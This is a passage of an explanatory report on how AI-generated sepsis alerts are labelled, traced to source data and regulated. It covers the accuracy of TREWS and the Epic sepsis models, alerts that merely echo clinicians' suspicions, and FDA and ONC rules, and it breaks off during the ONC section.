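# Labelling AI-generated clinical alerts and tracing them to source data so that staff can verify them

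## What a clinical alert is and what can be disclosed about it

A clinical alert is a message from software warning hospital staff that a patient may have, or may soon develop, a condition that needs action. The software analyses the patient's electronic health record, which holds measurements, test results, drugs and notes, and updates its calculation as new entries arrive. Some alerts are based on simple rules and others on artificial intelligence (AI). Many are false, so staff have reason to verify an alert by checking it against the source data and the patient before they act on it.

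Hospitals and software vendors can help staff check an alert by labelling it as AI-generated, linking it to the data behind it, giving reasons for it, or publishing facts about the software's accuracy. Sepsis is a hard test for all of these measures because sepsis alerts are widely used and often wrong, and the condition leaves staff little time.

### Sepsis

*The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) defined sepsis as "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection". This means that the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Hospital patients with suspected infection and even modest organ dysfunction have about a 10% risk of death. The risk exceeds 40% in septic shock, where blood pressure stays too low without drugs to support it. WHO's fact sheet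 *Sepsis* (2024) reports 48.9 million cases and 11 million deaths worldwide, based on data published in 2020. *Global, regional, and national sepsis incidence and mortality, 1990–2021* gives much higher figures for 2021, 166 million cases and 21.4 million deaths, though that year fell within a surge in sepsis deaths.

No single test settles whether a patient has sepsis. The common signs are fever or low temperature, a fast pulse, rapid breathing and confusion, and all of them have other causes. An older screening rule, the SIRS (systemic inflammatory response syndrome) criteria, requires abnormal results for at least two of temperature, heart rate, breathing and white blood cells. Singer and colleagues point out that many hospital patients meet this rule without ever developing an infection. It also missed one in eight intensive-care patients in Australia and New Zealand who had an infection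 and new organ failure. Laboratory proof is often lacking too. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the current international treatment guideline (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), reports that blood cultures are positive in only about 10–20% of patients with sepsis. The guideline therefore sorts patients into definite, probable, possible and unlikely sepsis, so clinicians themselves are often uncertain of the diagnosis.

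Waiting to be certain that a patient has sepsis can do harm. *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle*, a review of the evidence on early treatment, links delays in recognition and treatment to worsening organ dysfunction and higher mortality. According to the Society of Critical Care Medicine's summary of its *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), patients should receive antimicrobial drugs immediately, ideally within one hour of recognition, if they have possible, probable or definite septic shock, or probable or definite sepsis without shock. Where sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, the guideline panel suggests a rapid investigation first, then treatment within three hours if the concern persists. The panel rated the evidence for all these time limits as very low in certainty, but hospitals work to them.

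### From the record to the bedside

In an invented example, a 71-year-old man had bowel surgery two days ago. At 12:50 a nurse draws blood, and at 13:40 the laboratory posts a lactate of 2.6 mmol/L to his record (lactate tends to rise when tissues get too little oxygen). At 14:05 an assistant measures a pulse of 118 and enters it. At 15:00 the software collects his latest values, including a temperature of 38.4 °C from 09:10, because nobody has entered a newer one. It computes a risk score of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. This exceeds the hospital's threshold of 0.60, so a message goes to the nurse assigned to his bed. She can examine him and escalate by calling a doctor or a rapid response team, or she can dismiss the message.

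Systems in use differ at every step of this path. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that Sepsis Watch, a system at Duke University Hospital, updated its risk scores every hour and checked every five minutes for patients who met sepsis criteria. COMPOSER, a model from the University of California San Diego, sent its alerts to nurses in two emergency departments. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studied its effects there. *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* describes a children's service in which the assigned nurse receives the alert and informs a physician, who reviews the record and enters on a form whether sepsis is ruled out. Other hospitals summon a team, and Prescott and colleagues suggest a "code sepsis"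 protocol in which a positive screen brings several professions to the bedside at once.

Hospitals can also screen without software. *Impact of manual sepsis screening in hospitalized adult patients* defines manual screening as any process in which the person who screens, often a nurse, also assesses the patient at the bedside. The same person makes the observation and gives the warning at the same moment. With software, the nurse who receives the 15:00 message may not have taken any of the measurements in it, so verifying it becomes a separate task.

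### Rules, learned models and language models

A fixed-rule alert compares a few values with limits that experts set in advance. The Qatari alert fires when a child meets at least three of five criteria, including a temperature below 36 or above 38.5 °C and a breathing rate below 25 or above 50 a minute. The severe sepsis alert requires two of those criteria plus a sign of organ dysfunction, such as a lactate above 2.0 mmol/L. Anyone with the chart can repeat these calculations, as they can for NEWS2 (National Early Warning Score 2), which adds up points for vital signs. The 2026 guideline recommends NEWS2 and three similar tools over qSOFA, a cruder score, for screening in hospital, and leaves AI to future research.

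In a machine-learning alert, a program derives the weights from the records of past patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* (Bignami, Berdini and colleagues, 2025) describes one model that uses six vital signs and another, DeepAISE, that uses 65 variables every hour in intensive care. It also describes Sepsis ImmunoScore, the first AI algorithm for sepsis that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared, which uses 22 inputs and places patients in four risk categories. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* (Singla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), the main advantage over rules is that a model can respond to a combination of small changes over time before any one value crosses a fixed limit. However, staff at the bedside cannot redo the model's calculation themselves.

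The distinction between rules and models is not sharp. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes a screening tool at a 255-bed community hospital that combines six clinical variables by logistic regression, a standard statistical formula. A person could calculate the result by hand, but the formula's weights came from 10,792 past hospital stays. Not every model returns a score for every patient. COMPOSER marks a case as "indeterminate" when the data look unfamiliar, for instance because entries are missing or erroneous (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*).

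Language models, programs that process and write ordinary prose, let alert systems also use what doctors and nurses have typed. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* presents COMPOSER-LLM, which adds an open-source language model to COMPOSER. The language model extracts signs and symptoms from clinical notes and gives an explanation for each. It also evaluates alternative diagnoses, but only for patients whose score falls between 0.5 and 0.75, which happens about ten times a day on average.

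### Sensitivity and positive predictive value

When a hospital sets an alert threshold, it trades missed cases against false alerts. Sensitivity is the share of true cases in which the alert fires, and positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are true. The two can differ widely. Prescott and colleagues cite a comparison of 221,429 ambulance records in which NEWS2 had a sensitivity of 73.1% and a PPV of 6.5%.

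The gap arises because few of those patients had sepsis. Besides sensitivity, PPV depends on specificity (the share of people without sepsis for whom the alert does not fire, 81.6% in this case) and on prevalence, the share of all patients who have the condition:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Solving for prevalence gives about 1.7%, so roughly 172 of 10,000 such patients have sepsis. The tool flags 126 of them and misses 46. It also flags about 1,800 patients without sepsis, so only about one flag in fifteen is correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity on a unit where 20% of patients had sepsis, its PPV would be about 50%. An accuracy figure from one department can therefore mislead staff in another.

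### Four disclosures

An AI label shows that an AI system produced an alert or a record entry. Provenance records which data produced the alert, who or what collected them and when, and which software version calculated it. An explanation is an account of why the model gave this patient this score, usually a list of contributing factors. Model documentation covers the model in general: its purpose, training data and measured accuracy. They might look like this for the man on the surgical ward.

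| Disclosure | What the nurse sees | What she still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| AI label | "AI-generated sepsis alert" | Which values went into the score, and whether they were correct |
| Provenance | Pulse 118 at 14:05; lactate 2.6 from blood drawn at 12:50; temperature 38.4 °C at 09:10; model version 3.2 | Which of these values raised the score, and how often the model is right |
| Explanation | "Main factors: temperature, pulse, lactate" | How old the values are, and whether infection or the operation accounts for them |
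| Model documentation | "For adults in emergency departments", with sensitivity and PPV from a test there | Whether this alert, for this man, is true |

Each row gives her something to act on. The time beside the temperature shows that the reading is almost six hours old, and she can take a new one in a minute. The documentation shows that the developers built the model for emergency departments, but her patient is on a surgical ward. That is a problem for whoever chose the software, and she can do little about it at 15:00.

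A hospital can supply any one of the four disclosures alone. A vendor may attach only an AI label. In Qatar, the nurse receives the clinical indications with the alert, but an AI label would be inaccurate because a fixed rule produced the alert. A model can also have ample documentation and no explanation. Singla and colleagues list a test of Sepsis Watch on 205,005 emergency visits in a second health system, and note that explaining its scores was not that study's main focus. They class three of the eight models in their review as offering explanations and two as doing so in part. One of the three, the Artificial Intelligence Sepsis Expert, gives the top contributing factors. Such a list may or may not include the time of each measurement.

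When a fixed rule triggers an alert, the patient's values and the rule's limits give a nurse the whole reason for it, so provenance and explanation are almost the same. With machine learning, they differ. A complete provenance record for a model with 65 inputs would list 65 values with their times, but it would not show which ones raised the score. A short list of factors is quick to read, but it describes how the model calculated the score, and that calculation can be correct even when a pulse was mistyped. If a language model has taken a symptom from the notes, the nurse would need the original sentence and its date to check the claim.

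### Verification against the clock

Staff can rely on alerts too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's wrong advice, or to miss what it did not flag. For example, a doctor might start antibiotics because a mistyped pulse triggered an alert, or a nurse might overlook a confused, shivering patient because no alert came. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention to alerts that follows many false or useless ones. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Education on Nursing Decision-Making in Intensive Care Units* reports that intensive-care nurses receive hundreds of alerts a day, many of them false. At a PPV of 6.5%, someone who dismissed every alert unread would be right about fourteen times in fifteen, so this dangerous habit is easy to learn.

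*Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of health professionals' views, reports that some gave frequent false alerts, the resulting fatigue and the opacity of the algorithms as reasons for distrust. Nurses and acute-care physicians saw alerts as a complement to their own work and held that the clinician remains responsible for the decision. Clinicians with that responsibility need information they can check. But everything added to the screen takes time to read, and the one-hour limit has to cover the doctor's assessment, the blood cultures and drug preparation as well as any verification. The practical question is which disclosures let staff verify an alert in the time they have.

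## How often sepsis alerts are wrong, and in what ways

Most patients whom sepsis software flags do not have sepsis, even with the products that hospitals have adopted most recently. The software also misses patients who do have it. How often each error happens depends on the product, the hospital, the patients and how researchers count. The errors also have different causes, and information that reveals a mistyped pulse will not reveal that an alert merely reflects a doctor's existing suspicion.

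### The 2026 test of TREWS

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), which the company Bayesian Health sells, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, a news brief from the University of Minnesota. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared TREWS on 30 April 2026 under the name Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device. TREWS uses 115 items from the patient's record, including vital signs, laboratory results, medications and requests for a specialist's opinion. When its calculation crosses a threshold, it displays "Sepsis Risk High".

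FDA's *510(k) Summary Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* reports a test on 7,732 encounters (emergency visits or hospital stays) at four US hospitals. A computer program first set aside the encounters that were clearly free of sepsis, and physicians judged the rest. An alert counted as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after the time that physicians judged sepsis to have begun.

Of the 233 encounters with sepsis, 185 (79.4%) had a correct alert. Of the 7,499 without sepsis, 6,715 (89.5%) had no alert. These percentages are called positive and negative percent agreement in the summary because the comparison is with a panel's judgment, but they serve the same purpose as sensitivity and specificity.

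TREWS met its performance goal for negative agreement but not for positive agreement. The study plan required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to exceed 80% on both measures. The interval was 88.8% to 90.2% for negative agreement and 74.2% to 84.6% for positive agreement, where even the central estimate was just below 80%. The summary acknowledges the missed goal and relies on "the totality of device performance", including the accuracy of individual alerts.

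Counts per 1,000 encounters make the figures easier to use. About 3% of the encounters involved sepsis, so 1,000 of them would include 30 patients with sepsis and 970 without. TREWS would correctly flag about 24 of the 30 and miss 6. It would also flag 10.5% of the 970, or about 102 people. Staff would see 126 flagged patients, of whom 24 had sepsis:

PPV per encounter = 24 ÷ (24 + 102) ≈ 19%

Roughly four in five flagged patients do not have sepsis, although TREWS flags only one in ten patients without it. The reason is low prevalence, as with NEWS2 in the ambulance records. For half of the flagged patients to have sepsis at the same sensitivity, TREWS could wrongly flag only 24 of the 970 patients without it, which would require a specificity of 97.5%.

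Accuracy is lower still when each alert is counted separately. TREWS produced 1,895 alerts in the study, and 221 of them were true, a PPV of 11.7%. This is partly because the software recalculates as new data arrive, so one patient can set off several alerts. The 185 correctly flagged encounters averaged about 1.2 true alerts each, while the 784 wrongly flagged ones may have averaged as many as two false alerts each. The study also counted an alert as false if the patient did have sepsis but the alert fell outside the 24-hour window. A hospital that gives its nurses either percentage needs to say whether it refers to patients (19%) or alerts (12%).

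### The Epic models

Epic Systems, which supplies the electronic record in many US hospitals, released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's health system, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of the hospitalizations it flagged involved sepsis (its positive predictive value, or PPV). In 1,000 such hospitalizations, it would flag about 23 of the 70 with sepsis, miss the other 47, and flag about 170 without sepsis.

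In a later test in Houston, the results depended heavily on the time window. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 encounters from 2023. Sensitivity was 14.7% and PPV 7.6% when sepsis had to follow within six hours of the alert, but 41.5% and 31.4% when sepsis at any point in the encounter counted. The longer window includes alerts that came after onset, as happened in half of the encounters with both an alert and sepsis. The median warning time was zero minutes. Even these results may overstate the model's accuracy, because staff could see the alerts, and an alert could prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers then used to identify sepsis.

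Epic released a revised model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. Epic told the researchers that 731 hospitals were using the revised model in August 2025, while more than 100 health care organizations still used the original. Two other teams ran the revised model silently, calculating scores without showing them to clinicians. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, covers the three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) covers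 the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham.

| Health system | Encounters | Share with sepsis | Alert threshold (scale 0–100) | Sensitivity | PPV per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 32,642 | 4.1% | 14 | 60% | 13% |
| Oregon | 36,211 | 6.4% | 29 | 60% | 26% |
| Emory | 54,420 | 3.5% | 37 | 60% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 103,818 | 1.8% | 35 | 60% | 20% |
| Tufts | 31,951 | 3.3% | 25 | 62% | 14.5% |
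| Mass General Brigham | 198,494 | 2.9% | 9 | 82.4% | 11.4% |

Wong, Currey and colleagues made their four sites comparable by setting each site's alert threshold to give 60% sensitivity. At those thresholds, a score of 30 would set off an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not in Atlanta or Cleveland. The score alone therefore means little to a nurse who has moved from another hospital.

Prevalence explains only part of the differences in positive predictive value (PPV). Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as in Michigan, yet MetroHealth's PPV was higher because the model wrongly flagged about 4% of patients without sepsis there, compared with 17% in Michigan. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to predict when it begins in hospital, among complicated patients at a referral centre, than when patients already have it on arrival at the emergency department.

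The revised model performed better than the original on the same patients at the four sites. Its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. The AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. PPV rose from 7–14% to 13–26%.

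However, these results leave out some of the earliest cases. Epic advises disregarding a score from the first hour if no complete blood count is available yet, so Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria before they had a usable score. These exclusions ranged from 9.8% of septic encounters at Emory to 30.1% in Michigan. If about 30 of every 100 Michigan patients with sepsis were excluded, an alert with 60% sensitivity would catch 42 of the other 70, so its sensitivity across all 100 was nearer 42%.

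The revised model's figures, like those for TREWS, are lower when each prediction is counted separately. At Tufts, the PPV was 14.5% per patient, or six false alerts for each true one. When Tuttle and colleagues checked every hour whether a high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours, the PPV was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. They argue that the usual per-patient method favours the model. For patients with sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset, ignoring earlier false alerts. For everyone else, it uses the highest score of the whole stay, but those stays are typically short, which leaves less time for a false alert.

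Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. Wong, Currey and colleagues simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one and found that this greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the PPV stayed low. At Tufts, simulated muting for the same length of time cut the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. Tuttle and colleagues think that early false alerts in patients who later developed sepsis had muted the alerts that would have mattered. Their hospitals had not tuned the model to local patients, and tuning might have improved all of these results.

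The error rate also depends on the definition of sepsis. Mass General Brigham's model had a PPV of 11.4% under Sepsis-3, the definition it was trained on. The PPV was 6.8% under the definition US hospitals use for quality reporting, and 5.9% under the one the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance. Some "false" alerts therefore concern patients who would count as septic under another definition. Even so, Dutta and colleagues found no threshold at which more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis.

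### Circular alerts

An alert can be correct and still add nothing to what the doctor already knows. Suppose that the surgeon of the 71-year-old man in the earlier example visits him at 14:30, suspects an infection and orders blood cultures. If the model has learned that patients with such orders often turn out to have sepsis, his score rises, and at 15:00 the software warns of the danger that the surgeon has already recognized. The alert is circular because the surgeon's suspicion, recorded as an order, is one of its inputs. The nurse may still take the alert and the order for two independent signs of sepsis.

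The first Epic model included antibiotics among its predictors. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (*NEJM AI*, 2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested how well it predicted sepsis before clinicians acted. Its AUROC was 0.62 when they included every prediction made until patients met the sepsis criteria, but fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they excluded predictions made after the first sign that clinicians were planning treatment. Donna Tjandra pointed out that data from after clinicians first suspect sepsis can make a model look strong without helping anyone at the bedside (quoted in Smith, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions*, University of Michigan).

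The revised Epic model does better on this test. When Wong, Currey and colleagues repeated their analysis with a cut-off at the earliest order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. The median warning before that order ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across the four sites. Dutta and colleagues saw no drop for Sepsis-3 with a cut-off at the first culture or antibiotic order, and they concluded that performance did not degrade significantly. But when they used only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, although another measure, which gives more weight to PPV, improved. The revised model still uses drugs given and procedures as inputs, so hospitals cannot assume that it is free of circularity.

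The viewpoint article *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) explains why the usual checks miss the problem. Those checks detect data leakage, in which developers test a model with information that did not exist at the time of the prediction, such as a discharge code. A culture order passes a leakage check because it was already in the record when the model ran. But a patient whom nobody suspects of having sepsis has no such order, and an early warning would be most useful for that patient.

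Even with orders deleted from its inputs, a model can still pick up on staff concern. A worried nurse takes a patient's pulse more often, and the model can learn from the frequency of the readings as well as their values. Yang and colleagues cite an analysis of about 42.9 million hospitalizations in which models given only administrative data and the activity of the care team, with no vital signs, laboratory results or notes, came close to the published accuracy of models that used full records.

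The labels used to score alerts also depend on clinicians' judgment. Studies that identify Sepsis-3 from hospital records require a culture and antibiotics as evidence of suspected infection, so they count a patient whose sepsis nobody treated as not having it, and would score a correct alert for that patient as false. These studies can also place the onset of sepsis too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read summaries of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. The revised Epic model's median warning before that onset was 1.9 hours at Emory and 4.2 hours at MetroHealth. A typical alert there might therefore come after an attentive clinician would have started treatment, though it is easier to recognise sepsis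 in a tidy case summary than on a busy ward.

Yang and colleagues want developers to name an observable sign that clinicians have recognised sepsis, such as the first written suspicion or the first relevant test order, and to report the accuracy of predictions made before it. They offer no new data and acknowledge that their method has limits. A timestamp records when someone wrote an order, but that person may have suspected sepsis earlier. Excluding later predictions also changes which patients remain in the analysis and how common sepsis is among them. The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 in the NEJM AI study is therefore a reason for caution about using that model before treatment, but it doesn't measure how much of the model's performance depended on clinicians' recognition of sepsis.

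The same caution applies to TREWS. CIDRAP reports the company's claim that it is the first FDA-cleared AI device to detect sepsis before clinicians suspect it. The accuracy figures in FDA's summary compare alerts with the onset of sepsis, not with the first suspicion. Because the inputs include medications and requests for specialists, some correct alerts may have followed a clinician's concern. Such an alert can still help. If a nurse can see where it came from, for instance, she may learn of a concern that the surgeon never mentioned to her.

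### Finding the cause of a false alert

Some errors come from the input data, such as a mistyped pulse or a temperature that is hours old. FDA's summary states that Bayesian Health altered and removed inputs in simulations to test how this affected TREWS, but the summary gives no figures for the effect.

A gap in the record can make a patient look healthier or sicker than he is. At Mass General Brigham, the software assumed that a patient was breathing room air if the record had no entry for oxygen. If a nurse had not yet charted that a patient was on oxygen, he would look healthier than he was, and the software might not send an alert. Labels and data links can't help staff check an alert that never appears, so staff have to rely on their own observation for the six patients missed in every 1,000 TREWS encounters.

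Other errors arise because the model does not suit the patient. Bayesian Health has not validated TREWS in children, patients on maternity units, patients within 90 minutes after surgery or trauma patients who are not yet stable. Accuracy can also vary among the patients a model is intended for. Among patients without sepsis at Tufts, the revised Epic model flagged fewer than 1% of those under 34 but 32% of those over 69. At Mass General Brigham, its AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A nurse judging an alert for a particular patient cannot see these differences in a hospital-wide average.

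Other alerts are wrong even though every value is correct and recent and the patient belongs to the right group, because something other than sepsis caused the abnormal values. Pain, bleeding and a recent operation can all raise the pulse. No record of the data will expose this error, because the data are correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues, Tuttle and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues all counted false alerts without sorting them by cause, so we cannot tell from their results how many a nurse could catch by checking the source data and how many only by examining the patient. The table gives an example of each type of error, using the man on the surgical ward.

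| Error | How it could arise | Information that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistyped value | An assistant enters a pulse of 118 when the true figure is 88 | Earlier readings beside the new one, who or what recorded it, and a repeat measurement |
| Stale value | At 15:00 the software uses a temperature from 09:10 | The time of measurement beside the value |
| Missing value | He is on oxygen, nobody has charted it, and the software assumes room air | A list of absent inputs and of what the software put in their place; if no alert fires, only a check of the patient and his chart |
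| Wrong patient group | The developers tested the model on emergency patients, and he is recovering from bowel surgery | The groups in which the developers tested the model, and its measured accuracy on this ward |
| Circular input | The surgeon's order for blood cultures at 14:30 raises the score | The orders and drugs among the inputs, with their times and their effect on the score |
| True data, another cause | He is bleeding internally, which raises his pulse and lactate | An examination, his recent history and further tests; the alert's own data cannot settle it |

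## What regulators require an alert to show

The main US and EU rules on clinical software mostly require documentation of the model. They do not require a sepsis alert to show a nurse when each measurement behind it was taken, so they would not help her notice that the surgical patient's temperature was almost six hours old.

In the US, the FDA regulates software that counts as a medical device, and the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets standards for electronic record systems. The EU's AI Act adds duties to those in EU medical device law. Some US states also require AI disclosure, but mainly to patients.

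### The US exemption for software that staff can check

Software that helps to diagnose or treat disease normally counts as a medical device in the US, and FDA may have to review it before sale. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision-support software out of that definition. FDA's current reading of the exemption is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final guidance document. To qualify, software must meet all four of these criteria:

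1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory-test device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as treatment guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or give recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
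4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

The independent-review criterion gives vendors a commercial reason to be open. A vendor whose software meets the other criteria can avoid device regulation by letting professionals check how it reached its advice. FDA recommends that the software or its accompanying documents cover the following:

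- the purpose of the product, its intended users and its intended patients
- the inputs it needs, with plain-language instructions on how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be
- how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data they used, the results of clinical studies and any patient groups in which performance is untested or varies widely

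The output itself should also include relevant information about the individual patient and identify unknowns, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. The guidance is not binding, and a vendor may meet the criterion in another way.

The three items in the list are model documentation, which can go in a manual. The information about the individual patient is closer to provenance and explanation. In one of FDA's examples, software uses age and daily step count to suggest follow-up for people with chronic lung disease. It shows the date of the measurement and limitations such as days with no step data. In another example, software for follow-up after a mammogram fails the criterion partly because it does not show the doctor which key variables influenced its recommendations.

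FDA also wants vendors to avoid information overload by putting the facts most relevant to the decision first and making further detail available. Such a display would help the nurse on the surgical ward by showing her that the temperature was from 09:10 and that the record had no entry for oxygen.

### Why a sepsis alert does not qualify

A sepsis alert would still be a device even with that display. FDA holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet the independent-review criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for the advice. Its list of devices includes software that analyses a patient's information "to detect a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a professional. FDA counts this software as a device because it provides a specific diagnostic output or directive and because its alarm supports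 a time-critical decision.

Changing only the time frame of a prediction can change how FDA treats the software. FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, FDA regulates it as a device.

The exemption also depends on the software's inputs. FDA generally treats vital signs from separate clinical encounters as ordinary medical information, but it classes hourly pulse and oxygen readings as a pattern when software analyses them for signs of deterioration. A sepsis model that looks for trends in frequent readings could therefore fall outside the exemption, whatever it displays.

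FDA bases the time rule on automation bias, which it argues grows in urgent situations because users cannot adequately consider other information. A hurried nurse may read the warning and skip the evidence beneath it. She would then be relying primarily on the software, which the exemption is meant to rule out. On this view, someone has to test the software before she uses it, since she cannot be expected to do so during an emergency.

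The argument is convincing for information such as a validation study, which nobody can assess while a patient deteriorates, but weak for information such as the age of a reading, since a nurse can see in seconds that a temperature is six hours old. FDA's sepsis example does not mention AI, so it appears to cover fixed-rule alarms too. Staff can redo the Qatari children's alert by hand, but FDA would presumably still call such an alarm a device because the decision it supports is urgent.

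The time rule also weakens a vendor's incentive to build in transparency. A vendor can avoid FDA regulation of software for non-urgent decisions by showing inputs and missing values, but cannot do so for a sepsis alert, even though its users have the least time to search the record themselves.

Without the time rule, a vendor could avoid independent testing by attaching a long list of inputs that nobody has time to read. FDA is right to insist on testing, because hospitals need to know how often a product's alerts are wrong before they buy it. About four in five of the patients whom TREWS flagged in its FDA study did not have sepsis. But the time rule also removes an incentive to show staff the patient-specific basis for each alert, and this matters because FDA's rules for sepsis devices do not require that display.

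### The special controls for sepsis software

When FDA authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore on 2 April 2024, it created a device category for sepsis software, 21 CFR 880.6316 (FDA, 2024). The category covers software that uses "advanced algorithms" to help predict or diagnose sepsis, with or without alarms. FDA placed it in class II, the middle of its three risk classes. Products in this category must meet "special controls" as well as the general rules for devices, and a company with a similar new product must notify FDA before selling it.

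FDA identified four risks. The algorithm may put a patient in the wrong risk category, it may work poorly for some groups, staff may rely on it too much or misread it, and input data may be poor or missing. The special controls address these risks through testing, information for users and monitoring after release.

Before release, developers must test the software on patients who represent its intended population, with the range of data quality likely in use. The test data must be separate from the development data. Developers must report measures such as sensitivity and PPV, including results for relevant subgroups, and justify their performance goals clinically. They do not seem to need to meet every goal, since FDA cleared TREWS after it missed one.

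Developers must also study how the output changes when inputs vary and what happens when inputs are missing. If the software gives a risk score, they must check that the scores are monotonic, meaning that a higher score goes with a higher risk.

FDA's order requires a human-factors assessment showing that the intended users can operate the software safely and interpret its results correctly in the setting where they will use it. Of the order's controls, this one bears most directly on verification. However, the order does not require developers to test users with false alerts or to measure how many they catch. A nurse could pass such an assessment by showing that she understands "high risk", without having to notice that a mistyped pulse caused the alert.

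**Information with the output.** The user interface must present each output together with the information necessary to interpret it. This includes:

- a summary of the development and validation data, with the study sites, sample sizes and characteristics of the patients
- the validation results, and any groups for whom the software may perform differently
- a detailed description of the inputs and outputs, and how to interpret the outputs

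The product's labelling, which includes its instructions as well as any physical label, must also describe situations in which the software may not perform as expected. It must state that staff should not use the output as the sole basis for deciding whether a patient has sepsis or is at risk of it, and that the software is not for monitoring a patient's response to treatment.

The "sole basis" statement is sound advice, but it is the same for every patient. A nurse who reads it knows to look for other evidence, but not where this particular alert is weakest. An alert based on fresh vital signs would carry the same wording as one based on a six-hour-old temperature.

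The manufacturer needs a plan for detecting changes in the device's performance after release, finding their causes and assessing their effect on safety. The plan must include procedures for telling users how well the device currently performs. This could be one of the most useful requirements, because the accuracy of sepsis models varies so much between hospitals. The order doesn't specify how often users should receive the figures or whether each hospital should get its own.

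FDA's list of controls does not require an alert to link to each patient value behind it. For the man on the surgical ward, the description of inputs might list temperature, pulse and lactate. It would not have to show that his temperature dated from 09:10, that nobody had charted his oxygen or that his pulse had raised the score most. The list does not require an AI label or the software version either. A manufacturer can add any of these, and FDA might decide in a particular review that users need some of them to interpret the output.

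The FDA requires manufacturers of sepsis devices to test the effect of missing inputs before release. For exempt software, its guidance recommends telling the user which of the patient's inputs are missing. Both are worth doing, because a nurse can't learn from tests on past patients whether a current alert is missing a value.

### Source attributes in US record systems

ONC, part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), covers alerts by certifying the record systems that display them. Certification is voluntary, but The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) explains that providers need certified technology to take part in Medicare's Promoting Interoperability Program, which affects their payments. In survey data from 2024, 99% of hospitals reported having a certified system, according to The Legal 500's *ONC’s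 HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

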